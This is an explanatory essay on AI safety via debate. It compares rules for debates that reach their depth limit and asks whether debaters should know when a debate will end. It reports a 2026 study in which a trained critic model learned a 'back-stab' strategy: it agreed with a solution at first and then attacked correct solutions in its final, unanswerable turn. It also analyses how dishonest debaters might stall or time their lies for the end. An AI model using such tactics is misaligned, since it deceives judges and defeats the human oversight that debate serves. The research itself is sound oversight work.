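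Barnes discussed an extreme case in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. A model may rely on a rule of thumb because the rule worked throughout training. In principle, the model could defend the rule in a recursive debate by stating how well it worked on each half of the training data and letting the opponent dispute one half. The depth would be manageable, since 40 halvings reduce a trillion examples to one. But the debaters will not remember how the rule did on any particular part of the data, so they cannot say which half's result is misstated.

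Summarizing books poses a similar problem. Wu and colleagues give the example of love or resentment that builds through many small details. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so the theme can be missing from the final summary even if it runs through the whole book. Adding levels would not help, because each one drops more of the details. Wu and colleagues consider it an open question which tasks people can break down this way.

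## Who wins when the depth limit is reached before a checkable claim?

If an argument needs six levels and the format allows five, the judge ends up with a claim they cannot check, but the debate still needs a verdict or a score. That result also trains the debaters, so dishonest debaters will learn to run out of levels if doing so is rewarded.

Barnes and colleagues give a minimum standard for judging. Honesty is the best strategy if the judge prefers the honest debater more than half the time against every dishonest strategy. Stalling until the depth limit is one of those dishonest strategies, so honest wins in debates that finish do not make up for a truncation rule that a dishonest debater can exploit by stalling.

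### Two debates that stop one level early

Two small debates about primes make the rules easier to compare. Suppose the judge can check a range of five numbers but not a range of ten.

In the first debate, the disputed claim is false. This is the earlier debate about the primes up to 20, but the depth limit stops it at the numbers up to 10, where the dishonest debater says that there are 5 primes and the honest debater says 4. One more level would take them to the numbers from 6 to 10, which the judge could check.

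In the second debate, the claim is true. The honest debater says there are 4 primes from 11 to 20 (11, 13, 17 and 19), and the dishonest debater says 3. Splitting the range once more would give the judge two ranges of five numbers, but the debate has no levels left.

Both examples assume that the debaters cannot say anything about the smaller ranges, but the 2019 OpenAI rules let debaters write supporting claims and objections even in the last round. Under those rules, the honest debater in the first debate could still object that there is only one prime between 5 and 10, and a judge with enough time could check that. Allowing objections in the last round can therefore help almost as much as adding another level.

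### Letting the last round decide everything

Under the 2019 rules, whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The judge decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection added or on its own. According to the judge's instructions, both debaters are trying to be convincing, and exactly one of them is trying to be helpful and make true claims.

The debate is decided on a single claim so that any claim a debater makes could determine the outcome. A dishonest debater therefore risks losing by saying anything that is clearly false on close inspection. The judge can also look for evidence of a single lie instead of weighing two long arguments against each other.

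This works only if the judge can inspect the last claim. In the two prime debates, the judge has two numbers and no way to choose between them. If the judge guesses, the wrong side wins half the time. A dishonest debater who can always run the debate to its depth limit therefore has an even chance of winning with any answer, which is too high to meet the standard that Barnes and colleagues set.

The team's target of more than 90% correct verdicts also limits how often debates can reach the depth limit. Even if every completed debate ends correctly, guessing at the limit meets the target only if fewer than one debate in five reaches it. The 2019 rules make that harder because they let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue, including the one furthest from a leaf.

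A debate that ends early because the debaters have conceded every objection gives the judge more information than one that reaches the depth limit. The judge is instructed to conclude that any of the conceded objections would probably have been accepted after a debate about it, and that there are no other obvious objections the judge would have accepted. At a depth limit of zero, debaters can neither concede nor challenge objections, so the judge cannot tell whether the other side had a reply to the last ones.

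The judge is instructed to assume that a conceded objection would probably have succeeded. Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that this instruction was wrong, because debaters can have tactical reasons to concede. Suppose an honest debater would win 88% of the time after conceding a minor objection, but only 80% of the time if the whole debate came to depend on it. Conceding is the better move, even though the objection would fail four times out of five. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning benefits from raising any objection with a more than 10% chance of success.

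The right instruction is hard to find because the problem is circular. What the judge can infer from a concession depends on when debaters choose to concede, and they make that choice based on what they expect the judge to infer.

### Falling back on what the judge already believes

Christiano thought that a shallow debate should usually end in a tentative answer. If a debater says that X is true because Y and Z are true, and no levels are left, the judge should accept this only if Y, Z and the step from them to X are all self-evident. Otherwise, "I don't know but I suspect X" is a better answer than "definitely X".

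One advantage is that circular arguments gain little, because the judge is very uncertain about the claims at the bottom and that uncertainty carries over to everything they support. If a conclusion needs four independent claims to be true, and the judge thinks each is 90% likely, the conclusion is only about 66% likely. With 16 such claims, it is about 19% likely. But unfinished honest arguments lose support in the same way.

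In the prime debates, the verdict now depends on what the judge already knows. Suppose the judge vaguely remembers that about four in ten small numbers are prime and that primes become rarer as numbers grow. For the numbers up to 10, the judge is 60% confident that there are 4 primes rather than 5, which is correct. For 11 to 20, the judge expects fewer and is 60% confident that there are 3, but there are actually 4.

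True claims that sound surprising therefore do badly. The OpenAI team looked for physics questions that smart, attentive judges often get wrong, and on those questions a judge's first guess is a poor fallback. That guess is at least openly tentative, so anyone relying on it knows that the debate did not settle the question, and a training process could give it less weight than a verdict based on a leaf.

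### Charging for each level

The OpenAI team's 2020 rules deduct a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next topic. Barnes explained the reasoning in the interview with Filan (2021). When two physicists each accuse the other of a mistake, a judge who knows no physics can only guess which mistake to look into, but the debaters know which one is real. An honest debater can lose points over several levels, reach an obvious flaw, win, and regain all the lost points, while a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points and never finds a flaw that would restore them.

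Suppose a debater gains 10 points for winning and loses 1 for each level used. An honest debater who needs three levels to win finishes with 7 points, while a dishonest debater who uses three levels and finds nothing finishes with −3. The deduction also acts as a second depth limit, because even a certain win gains nothing once it takes ten levels.

The charge also penalizes stalling to force a draw. Barnes told Filan that the team worried as much about a dishonest debater forcing a draw as about one winning, because a method that keeps producing draws is unusable.

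Charging for levels seems to allow a different kind of draw. Suppose a dishonest debater supports an answer with a circular argument. The honest debater gives another answer but has no reason to pay for levels that would only repeat the argument. If the dishonest debater does not pay either, the debate ends with two answers and apparently no way to choose between them.

Barnes replied that the judge should not trust any claim the debaters disagree about unless one of them accepts a penalty to show the argument for it. The dishonest answer then gains nothing from the stalemate. If the honest debater has an argument that reaches a leaf, they will accept the penalty, show the argument and win. An answer whose supporting argument never ends therefore loses to one with a finite argument and draws with one that has no support.

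This deals with endless arguments, but at the limit the judge cannot tell an endless argument from an honest one that needs one more level. Suppose the honest debater in the first prime debate gives up a point to move from the numbers up to 20 to the numbers up to 10. The judge does not trust the false count, but only the honest debater has lost a point. In the second debate, the honest debater can give up a point to defend the true count and still run out of levels. A debater who expects this will not give up the point, and the judge will not trust the true count either.

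Deducting points for each level also assumes that the honest debater knows where the flaw is. Against an obfuscated argument, an honest debater may choose the wrong branch each time and lose points at every level.

### Scoring probabilities instead of naming a winner

Barnes and Christiano score the probabilities that debaters state, because picking a winner would reward overconfidence. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever came closer, the dishonest debater wins whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time.

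The solution was a proper scoring rule, under which debaters expect to score highest by stating the probability they believe. With a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 by exaggerating in each of the 98 cases where the claim is true, and loses about 5.3 in each of the two where it is false. Over 100 debates, the gains total about 2 and the losses about 10.6. Training then has to maximise the expected score instead of the chance of winning.

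These calculations assume that the judge finds out whether the claim is true, but at the depth limit the score has to come from the judge's best guess. In the first prime debate, the judge is 60% confident that there are 4 primes up to 10. Suppose the honest debater gives that answer a probability of 99%, while the dishonest debater gives each answer 50%. If the score weights the two possible answers by the judge's confidence, the honest debater scores about 1.2 less than the dishonest debater, even though the judge leans towards the honest answer. In the second debate, where the judge leans the other way, the gap is about 2.1.

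The honest debater would score best by giving the true answer a probability of 60% in the first debate and 40% in the second, matching the judge's own probabilities. The rule therefore rewards debaters for predicting the judge, although it was designed to reward accurate beliefs about the world.

### Fixed defaults

A format can also set in advance whether an unresolved claim wins or loses. If unresolved claims lose, both the false count in the first prime debate and the true count in the second lose. If unresolved claims stand, both counts win. Similarly, in some theoretical protocols, the debater who makes the claims wins if the other never objects.

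Rejecting unresolved claims is cautious when the claim is that a program is safe to use. But if the claim is that the program has a security flaw, rejecting it could leave people using a dangerous program. The designer therefore has to consider how each question is worded and which mistake would do more harm.

Recursion makes it less clear who is making the claim. Under the 2019 rules, a new round can be about either debater's argument, so a debater who began by attacking an answer may be defending a claim of their own by the last round. If the default ruling goes against whoever defends the last claim, the dishonest debater will try to end on one of the honest debater's claims, and if it favours the defender, on one of their own.

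Tying the default to the original answer prevents this, but one debater then knows from the start that they will win if the debate runs out of levels. If the rule rejects unresolved answers, that debater is the one attacking the original answer. When the original answer is true, the attacker is the dishonest debater and can win just by keeping the debate from reaching a checkable claim.

### Declaring a draw

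A draw gives neither side an unearned win, but it still benefits a dishonest debater who would otherwise lose. Barnes and colleagues listed delay and confusion as ways to force a draw, and thought cross-examination might introduce more ways.

A debater can also use an argument that neither side fully understands. In one test, Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. The honest side believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used the Bernoulli principle, which says that faster-moving fluid has lower pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the mistake. A judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it is simpler, but that would mean weighing two large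 arguments, which recursion is supposed to make unnecessary.

Penalising both debaters when a debate is inconclusive could discourage draws. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* quotes an argument against this by Vojtech Kovarik. In his example, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise their chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should mention the flaw if confusion leads to a draw, but keep quiet if it means that both sides lose.

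For example, suppose the debater would win half the time without mentioning the flaw. If the debater mentions it, the judge is confused in one debate out of ten, and the debater wins 55% of the others. The debater then wins 49.5% of all debates, and the opponent wins 40.5%. If the remaining 10% count as draws, mentioning the flaw helps the debater, who now wins more often than the opponent. If they count as losses for both, mentioning the flaw lowers the debater's share of wins from 50% to 49.5%, so the debater doesn't mention it.

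Kovarik worries more broadly that any departure from pure competition could give debaters a reason to ignore each other's mistakes to protect their combined score. A draw keeps the debaters in competition but leaves the judge without an answer.

### Making earlier claims count

Each of these rules is more dangerous when the last round decides the whole debate, because a debater can make an indefensible claim early and still win. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20. The honest debater correctly says that there are 8, but writes 18 instead of 19 when listing them. The dishonest debater objects to the 18, and the honest debater, who has not noticed the slip, challenges the objection. The next round is about whether 18 is prime. The dishonest debater wins that round and therefore the whole debate, although the count of 9 is wrong.

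The OpenAI team later worked on rules that would return to the original claim after the debate about a subclaim. The debaters could then make new arguments, and one of them might realise that they should concede. A debater whose original claim was untenable would eventually lose points for it, in addition to whatever they had won or lost on the subclaim. In the example, the dishonest debater would be right about 18 but still lose points for the 9.

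Returning to the parent claim can also help when a debate runs out of levels. The honest debater can then try a different argument, which might reach a checkable claim in fewer levels. But this takes more of the judge's time, and there may be no shorter argument. If there isn't, the judge needs one of the other rules to settle the dispute.

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski scores every statement as it is made. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement defeats the previous one, assuming that nobody will refute it. If it appears to, the debater who made it gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. The scores add up over the debate, so a later success does not erase an earlier penalty.

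Demski gives the example of someone who asks what to do with a $100 bill they found. The first AI suggests a kitten. The second replies that the person might have to move to an apartment that does not allow pets, and suggests buying donuts for colleagues instead. This convinces the judge, so the first AI has −2 points and the second has 1. The first then answers that a friend would take the kitten, and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. This convinces the judge again, the second AI concedes, and both finish with −1. If the debate had stopped one turn earlier, the second AI would have won by three points with an argument that had a good answer.

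The penalty is larger than the reward because the debate might end before anyone can expose a lie. Suppose a debater whose last argument was defeated tells a lie that earns 1 point. The debate then ends with probability *p*, and otherwise the opponent exposes the lie. If the penalty for being defeated is 1 point, the lie gains *p* points on average, so it is always worth trying. If the penalty is 2 points, it gains 2*p* − 1 on average. With a 10% chance that the debate ends, the lie gains 0.1 points on average under the smaller penalty and loses 0.8 under the larger one. If the turn is certain to be the last, the liar keeps the point under either penalty.

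Demski later added a note, after a discussion with Shah, conceding that the essay gives little reason to prefer this scoring to a zero-sum game. The scoring was supposed to stop a dishonest debater from arguing forever. But if there is always another convincing lie, the judge cannot tell honest debaters from dishonest ones under any scoring.

### Which mistakes each rule makes

The table applies each rule to the two prime debates, with the same judge throughout. The judge is 60% confident that there are 4 primes up to 10 and 60% confident that there are 3 primes from 11 to 20.

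| Truncation rule | False claim: 5 primes up to 10 | True claim: 4 primes from 11 to 20 | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last round decides, and the judge guesses at random | Wins half the time | Loses half the time | Accepts false claims and rejects true ones |
| Judge falls back on prior belief | Judge tentatively rejects it | Judge tentatively rejects it | Accepts plausible falsehoods and rejects surprising truths |
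| Debaters pay for each level | Judge does not trust it, but the honest debater loses the payment | Judge does not trust it | Rejects true claims that need more levels |
| Judge's belief determines the score for stated probabilities | A debater who hedges at 50% outscores a confident honest one | The same, by a wider margin | Penalises justified confidence |
| Unresolved claims lose | Loses | Loses | Rejects true claims |
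| Unresolved claims stand | Wins | Wins | Accepts false claims |
| Draw | No verdict | No verdict | Leaves false claims unrefuted and true ones unproven |
| Debate returns to the parent claim | Loses if the honest debater finds a shorter argument | Wins if the honest debater finds a shorter argument | Depends on the rule that settles the parent claim |
| Judge scores each statement | Costs 2 points if the last objection is convincing | Costs 2 points if the last objection is convincing | Rejects true claims when a convincing objection comes last |

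A format can combine several of these rules. The 2020 OpenAI rules used both payments and probability scores, so when neither debater would pay for another level, their stated probabilities still earned or lost them points. A designer could also count unresolved claims as losses but record them separately from claims the judge checked and found false. Otherwise, training would treat an answer with a long but sound argument the same as a false one, and debaters would learn to prefer answers they can defend within the limit, even when they know a better one.

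## Should the debaters know when the debate will end?

How debaters behave depends partly on whether they know when the debate will end. Under the 2019 OpenAI rules they do, because each round has a stated depth limit, one lower than the last. Abram Demski asked Christiano about this in a July 2020 online discussion, *How should AI debate be judged?* Christiano confirmed that debaters know the length, but Demski thought they shouldn't.

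### Lies timed for the end

Demski objects by reasoning backwards from the last statement. Nobody can answer it, so the debater who makes it can say something indefensible at no risk. One step earlier, the opponent has only one reply, so a lie is safe if exposing it takes more than one reply. Two steps earlier, a lie is safe if exposing it takes more than two, and so on back to the start.

Suppose the judge can check only one number at a time and the debaters halve the range at every level. Exposing a false count of primes then takes three levels for a range of 8 numbers and ten levels for a range of 1,024. The smallest range for which a debater can safely misstate the count doubles with each remaining level, from two numbers when the debater knows that no levels remain to 16 when three remain.

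Telling the debaters when the debate will end does little harm if the whole tree fits within the limit. In a ten-level debate about 1,024 numbers, the disputed range shrinks as fast as the levels run out, so there are always just enough levels left to settle the dispute. Shah argued more generally, in a later exchange with Demski, that the honest debater gets the last word if every line of argument ends before the debate does. Knowing the end is dangerous when the tree is deeper than the limit, or when the format lets a debater raise something new near the end instead of narrowing the existing dispute.

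### A random end

Demski suggested ending the debate at random, with the same chance of stopping after every round. The expected remaining length is then always the same, so no round is a safer time to lie than any other. Keeping a fixed limit secret wouldn't work, because debaters trained on thousands of debates of the same length would learn when they end. Picking the limit at random from one to ten rounds, each equally likely, wouldn't work either, because anyone who reaches round ten knows it is the last.

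If each round leads to another with probability 0.8, debates last five rounds on average. But an honest debater who needs five further rounds gets them only 33% of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup>).

| Chance of another round | Average length | Chance of 1 further round | Chance of 5 | Chance of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 rounds | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 5 rounds | 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 10 rounds | 90% | 59% | 35% |
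| 0.98 | 50 rounds | 98% | 90% | 82% |

For the honest debater to get those five rounds 90% of the time, debates must have an average length of about 48 rounds. At the 2019 character limits, reading 48 rounds would take over half an hour, while the target for the whole debate is ten minutes. Many debates would finish sooner because they stop when nobody has an objection left, but a dishonest debater who keeps finding new objections could use up the remaining rounds.

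A random end also changes which lies are risky. In a debate with ten known levels, a false opening count for 1,024 numbers is always exposed if the honest debater can find the wrong half each time, but a lie in the last round never is. If the debate instead has a 0.8 chance of continuing after each level, the opening lie is exposed only 11% of the time. A lie that takes one more level to expose is caught 80% of the time, whenever the debater tells it. Catching more last-round lies doesn't seem to make up for missing most opening lies, because the judge was asked about the opening claim.

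Demski used random stopping again in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. The 2-point penalty for a defeated statement is enough to deter a lie that can be exposed on the next turn. But if exposing the lie takes five more turns, with a 20% chance of stopping before each, a lie that earns 1 point gains about 0.34 points on average, ignoring any points scored in between. Deterring it would take a penalty of more than 3 points, or more than 9 if exposing it takes ten turns. Honest debaters would also incur these larger penalties whenever a false but convincing objection came just before the end.

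### Why Christiano disagreed

Christiano answered that with a random end "the debate really doesn't seem to work". He didn't explain further, but his other comments in the same discussion suggest a fuller argument. He didn't apply those comments to random stopping himself, so the argument below is a reconstruction.

Christiano's advice to judges depends on how much of the debate is left. With no time left, the judge makes a best guess. With *N* + 1 steps left and no challenge from either side, the judge assumes that both debaters could have defended all their statements in a debate of length *N*. The lack of a challenge is therefore better evidence for a claim early in a debate than late, and is no evidence at the very end. Christiano hoped that judges could draw stronger conclusions as *N* grows, but said that exactly what they can infer is the open research question. The judge's assumption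 is false early in training, and even after training, the lack of a challenge shows only that neither debater expects to gain much from making one.

When a debate ends at a random point, an opponent's silence is harder to interpret. The opponent may know that a claim is false but not challenge it, because the debate will probably end before they can prove it. The judge can later count how many rounds followed each claim, but the opponent did not know that number when deciding whether to challenge the claim.

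Not knowing when the debate will end also stops the honest debater from planning. Christiano expected a good debater with *T* + 1 levels left to make statements that they could defend in *T*. Suppose the dispute is about 16 numbers and exactly two levels remain. Halving the range would take four levels, so the honest debater splits it into quarters and reaches a single number in two. If the debate instead continues to each new level with probability 0.8, quartering reaches a single number only 64% of the time, and halving 41%.

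Christiano and Demski also wanted different things from debate. Christiano cared mostly about what he called the ambitious thesis, that debate can settle questions whose full argument is far too large to show a human. Demski was willing to give up that thesis and defend a more modest one. If every bad argument has a short rebuttal that the judge can understand, ending the debate at random does little harm, because the opponent needs only one more turn. It does far more harm if the rebuttal is many levels down.

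A designer could combine the two approaches by guaranteeing some levels and making the end random after that. With five further rounds guaranteed and a 0.8 chance of continuing after each later one, an opening claim that needs five levels always gets them. A debater who lies in the last guaranteed round still has an 80% chance of getting a reply. But the average debate could last ten rounds instead of five, and arguments that need more than the guaranteed levels could still be cut off at random.

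### A critic that saved its attack for the last turn

A training study from July 2026 gives some evidence that debaters learn to exploit a last turn that their opponent cannot answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) credit the study to Wells and colleagues in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The study used a format called Propose-Critique-Decide, in which one debater (the proposer) solves a problem, another (the critic) criticises the solution, and a judge decides whether to accept it. The two-turn version stops after the first criticism. In the four-turn version, the proposer replies and the critic responds once more, so the critic speaks last in both versions.

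The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues' set of competition mathematics questions. Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct played both debaters. The judge was either the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B or another copy of the Qwen model, and training changed only the debaters. For comparison, the researchers trained a proposer without a critic, once with rewards from the judge and once with rewards for correct answers.

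The proposer's accuracy on new questions rose in every run. With the small judge, both debate versions did better than the proposer judged alone and worse than the proposer rewarded for correct answers. With the Qwen judge, the four methods performed similarly, probably because that judge could already distinguish right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start. These results come from a single random seed, so the methods could rank differently in another run.

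In the four-turn version, by contrast, the small judge became much worse at telling good solutions from bad after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct ones. The Qwen judge also got worse, but more slowly and by less. The critic had learned to attack every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emphatic language.

The critic had also learned to agree in its first turn that the solution appeared correct, which left the proposer with nothing to rebut. It would then declare the solution incorrect in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The researchers called this a "back-stab" strategy.

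This is close to what Demski predicted, and the critic learned it in training without being told to wait. Each training step used 512 debates with the same number of turns, so leaving the length out of the prompt would have done little to hide it. A random end might have made waiting less attractive. If the debate stopped with probability 0.2 after each turn, a critic who agreed at first would reach a fourth turn only 64% of the time. In the other 36% of debates, the judge would see only its agreement.

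But the experiment did not isolate the effect of a known end. The critic earned its reward only when the judge rejected the solution, whether or not its criticism was honest. The researchers blamed both this incentive and the critic's last turn. They did not train a version in which the proposer spoke last, so the two causes are hard to separate. Kenton and colleagues add that the starting model had already largely mastered these questions, which would have left the critic with mostly correct solutions to criticize and few honest ways to win.

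The critic's advantage may also have come from seeing the whole solution before attacking it. In a summary also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest this explanation for a similar imbalance in their own experiments: the proposer has to write a solution that withstands any criticism, while the critic can tailor its criticism to that solution. If so, ending the debate at a random point would help less, because the critic would still move second.

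The format was also not recursive. The critic won by making forceful assertions about a whole solution, not by retreating to a subclaim too deep for the judge to check. In a recursive debate, the critic would have had to pick a particular step, which the judge could have examined alone. How much this would help probably depends on the judge, since even the stronger one gradually yielded to the critic.

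Whether the critic's lies matter depends on what the debate is for. Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the proposer's first answer after training, so they accept a critic who lies as long as the answers improve. In the July study, the answers improved even as the judge got worse, presumably because the judge was still somewhat more likely to accept correct solutions than wrong ones. The critic's lies matter more if people are supposed to use a recursive debate's verdict to decide which claim to believe.

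### Do judges favour the last speaker?

Several studies that involved no training also found that language-model judges favour whoever speaks last. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) reports this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Debatrix* (2024), GPT-4 judged debates between four teams and always picked one of the two that spoke in the second half, usually the last team to speak. These are old models, and neither result shows whether the last speakers won because nobody could answer them or because the judge gave more weight to recent text.

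*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of taking turns. Four models debated 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, with three turns each and Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. When the second debater could see the first one's argument from the same round, the judge showed a significant bias towards the second, who had one more chance to attack and the final word. Because the questions had no correct answers, the study could not measure how many wrong verdicts the bias caused. All three studies used language models as judges, so they don't show whether people would have the same bias.

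### Making the last turn safer

The Propose-Critique-Decide researchers suggested having both debaters write their final statements at the same time. The 2019 OpenAI rules already do this for arguments and objections, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose simultaneous turns in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* to avoid favouring the second speaker. This makes the ending fairer because neither debater can answer the other's last statement, but the final claims are no easier to check because both statements go unanswered. A proposer whose critic has agreed so far also does not know what to defend against.

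Making agreement binding would deal with the back-stab more directly. In the 2019 rules, a debater who concedes an objection has to accept it as part of the argument. Similarly, a critic who called a solution correct could lose the right to reject it later. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) uses a format in which the critic chooses at the start whether to agree or disagree, and both debaters can see the reasons for that choice throughout. A dishonest critic could still disagree from the start, but the proposer would be able to reply. The drawback is that an honest critic who noticed a mistake late could not report it.

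Another suggestion from the July study was to penalize the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious. The proposer needs an extra turn to do this, which gives it the last word and lets it falsely call a valid criticism spurious. A large penalty can also discourage valid criticism. Suppose a valid criticism earns 1 point, but the judge mistakes one in ten for a spurious one and deducts 10 points. An honest critic then loses 0.1 points on average by making a valid criticism, and does better by staying silent. Kenton and colleagues instead limited each criticism to 150 words, which kept their critic from dominating but left it less room to explain subtle errors.

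The judge could also give less weight to claims that came too late for anyone to test, which is how Christiano's advice works. In the final turn, an objection that the judge can check directly would still count, but one that needs two more levels of debate would count for little, however confidently the critic states it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used a simple version of this rule in debates about who was guilty in a detective story. Rebuttals could reinterpret evidence already raised but could not introduce new evidence.

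Under this rule, debaters gain nothing by saving an uncheckable claim for the end, so it matters less whether they know when the debate will end. The drawback is that true claims made late also lose weight. The judge also has to apply the discount even when a debater argues hard against it, which the small judge in the July study would probably have failed to do. A designer could enforce part of the rule by removing new objections from the final turn before the judge reads it, but someone would then have to decide which objections are new and which only develop an earlier one.

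## Which questions does a depth limit put out of reach?

A depth limit restricts which questions a debate can settle, even if both debaters play perfectly and nobody stalls. Irving and colleagues studied this by replacing the human judge with a fast computer program and giving the debaters unlimited computing power. They asked how hard a question a debate can settle in a given number of turns. Their answer comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them.

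A program is "fast" here if its running time is at most some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. Computer scientists call this polynomial time. A program that tries every combination is usually not fast, because each extra symbol in the question can double its running time.

### What each extra turn adds

Without any debate, the judge can answer only the questions that a fast program can solve alone. This is the class P.

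One turn adds questions whose answers the judge can check but perhaps not find. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a significantly faster method than trying all the groups, and there are far too many to try. But if a debater, Alice, names 300 people, the judge only has to check 44,850 pairs. If Alice can't name a group, the judge concludes that none exists, since a debater with unlimited computing power would have found one. Questions of this kind make up the class NP.

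A second turn lets the other debater, Bob, reply. Suppose the question is whether Facebook could close 1,000 accounts so that no group of 300 mutual friends is left. Alice names the accounts. The judge can't search all the remaining users for a group, but Bob can, and wins by naming one that Alice missed. With a third turn, the question could be whether Facebook can pick 10,000 users for a trial so that 300 mutual friends remain whichever 100 users drop out. Alice picks the users, Bob picks the dropouts, and Alice names a group among the rest. (Strictly, these classes describe how difficulty grows, so the numbers in the examples would have to grow with the network.)

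The classes form a ladder called the polynomial hierarchy, with P at the bottom and one rung for each turn. A debate with a fixed number of turns reaches a fixed rung, however large the question is. A depth limit caps the number of levels, and therefore the number of turns. In the debate about primes, each level takes two turns, because Alice states the counts and Bob picks the half to dispute, so ten levels reach rung 20. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) count the same way in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, where *n* arguments from each side reach rung 2*n*.

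Nobody has proved that the higher levels of the polynomial hierarchy contain any questions that P does not. If P equals NP, every level equals P, and the judge could settle alone everything that a debate of fixed length can settle. Fortnow believes that P and NP differ, but wrote on the blog Computational Complexity in December 2026 that there are no good approaches to proving it.

### Questions that no fixed limit covers

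Counting seems to need more than any fixed number of turns. Alice can show that a group of 300 mutual friends exists by naming it, but she can't feasibly show that there are exactly eight billion such groups by naming them one by one. The main evidence is Toda's theorem that every problem in the polynomial hierarchy reduces to counting solutions, which Fortnow describes in an earlier post, *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). If some fixed number of turns were enough for counting, the hierarchy would therefore stop growing at about that level, which complexity theorists generally don't expect.

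A debate can settle exact counts if the number of turns can grow with the question. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about how many primes have at most 100 digits. The best direct method that Irving and colleagues cite would take around 10<sup>50</sup> steps. A debate that repeatedly halves the range takes 333 levels for 100 digits and 665 for 200. With a limit of five levels, Alice would have to divide each range into 10<sup>20</sup> parts for 100 digits, which is too many to write down.

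If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, a debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows the same way, with no limit on time. Counting primes is in PSPACE because a computer can test the numbers one after another and store only the running total. Finding perfect play in Go is also in PSPACE if the rules limit the number of moves.

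So few turns are enough for such long calculations because the debaters keep halving the part in dispute. A computer with 1,000 bits of memory has at most 2<sup>1000</sup> possible states, and if it returns to an earlier state, it loops forever, so any calculation that finishes takes at most 2<sup>1000</sup> steps. Alice states what the memory contains halfway through, Bob picks the half with the error, and after at most 1,000 halvings they disagree about a single step. The depth depends on how much memory the calculation needs, and a calculation that takes twice as long needs only one more level. But Alice must be able to write down the whole memory, and she couldn't do that in the OpenAI team's example, where the computation was too large to describe.

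These results describe how the required depth grows, so a debate designer cannot use them to determine whether a particular question needs five levels or fifty.

### Why the debaters need unlimited computing power

In the debate about 100-digit primes, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice miscounted, so someone still has to count the primes. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

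Lechner and colleagues doubt that even a superhuman AI system could solve the hardest cases of the hardest NP problems. AlphaFold seems to solve one such problem, predicting protein shapes, but they think it has probably learned patterns in the cases found in nature. If they are right, the ladder gives only an upper bound on what a depth limit could allow. Real debaters may fail on questions well below that bound, because they can miss an error that an unlimited debater would find.

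### Exchanging depth for length

A shallow debate can sometimes replace a deep one if the debaters write more. *Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the question and transcript that the judge has to read to reach the right verdict. Text the judge never reads does not count, so the transcript can be very long.

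Suppose a circuit has 2<sup>20</sup> gates (about a million) and a depth of 1,000, meaning the longest path from an input to the output passes through 1,000 gates. Alice says the output is 0, and Bob says it is 1.

In one protocol, the debaters follow the circuit down from its output to one of its inputs. The layers alternate between AND gates, which output 1 only if both inputs are 1, and OR gates, which output 1 if at least one input is 1. Alice points to an input she claims is 0 at each AND gate, and Bob points to an input he claims is 1 at each OR gate.

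Suppose Alice is right. An AND gate that outputs 0 has at least one input of 0, so Alice always has a correct choice. An OR gate that outputs 0 has only inputs of 0, so Bob has to pick a 0. The path therefore ends at an input that is 0. If Bob is right, the path ends at a 1 by the same reasoning. The judge reads up to 1,000 choices to find where the path ends and then reads that input, which is at most 1,001 bits in total.

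In the other protocol, described earlier, Alice writes out the value of every gate and Bob can dispute one. If Alice's output is wrong, some gate must be the first with a wrong value on the way up from the inputs. That gate's inputs are correct, so its value cannot follow from them. The judge can see this from the gate and its two inputs alone, which is why 23 bits are enough. If Bob accepts, or disputes a gate whose value does follow from its inputs, Alice wins. Writing a 1 for the output doesn't help Alice, because Bob then wins by pointing to it.

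| | Following the circuit down | Writing out every gate |
|---|---|---|
| Times the dispute narrows | 1,000 | 1 |
| Bits the debaters write | 1,000 | 1,048,596 |
| Bits the judge reads | 1,001 | 23 |
| General limit on what the judge reads | depth + 1 | log<sub>2</sub>(size) + 3 |

Writing everything out helps most when a circuit is deep. If the same gates formed 21 layers, following the circuit down would take 22 bits, one fewer than writing everything out.

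If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge needs at least about 20 readings, because those readings must be able to lead to any of the bits. A judge who chooses what to read at random, and accepts being wrong up to a third of the time, can save at most about three readings.

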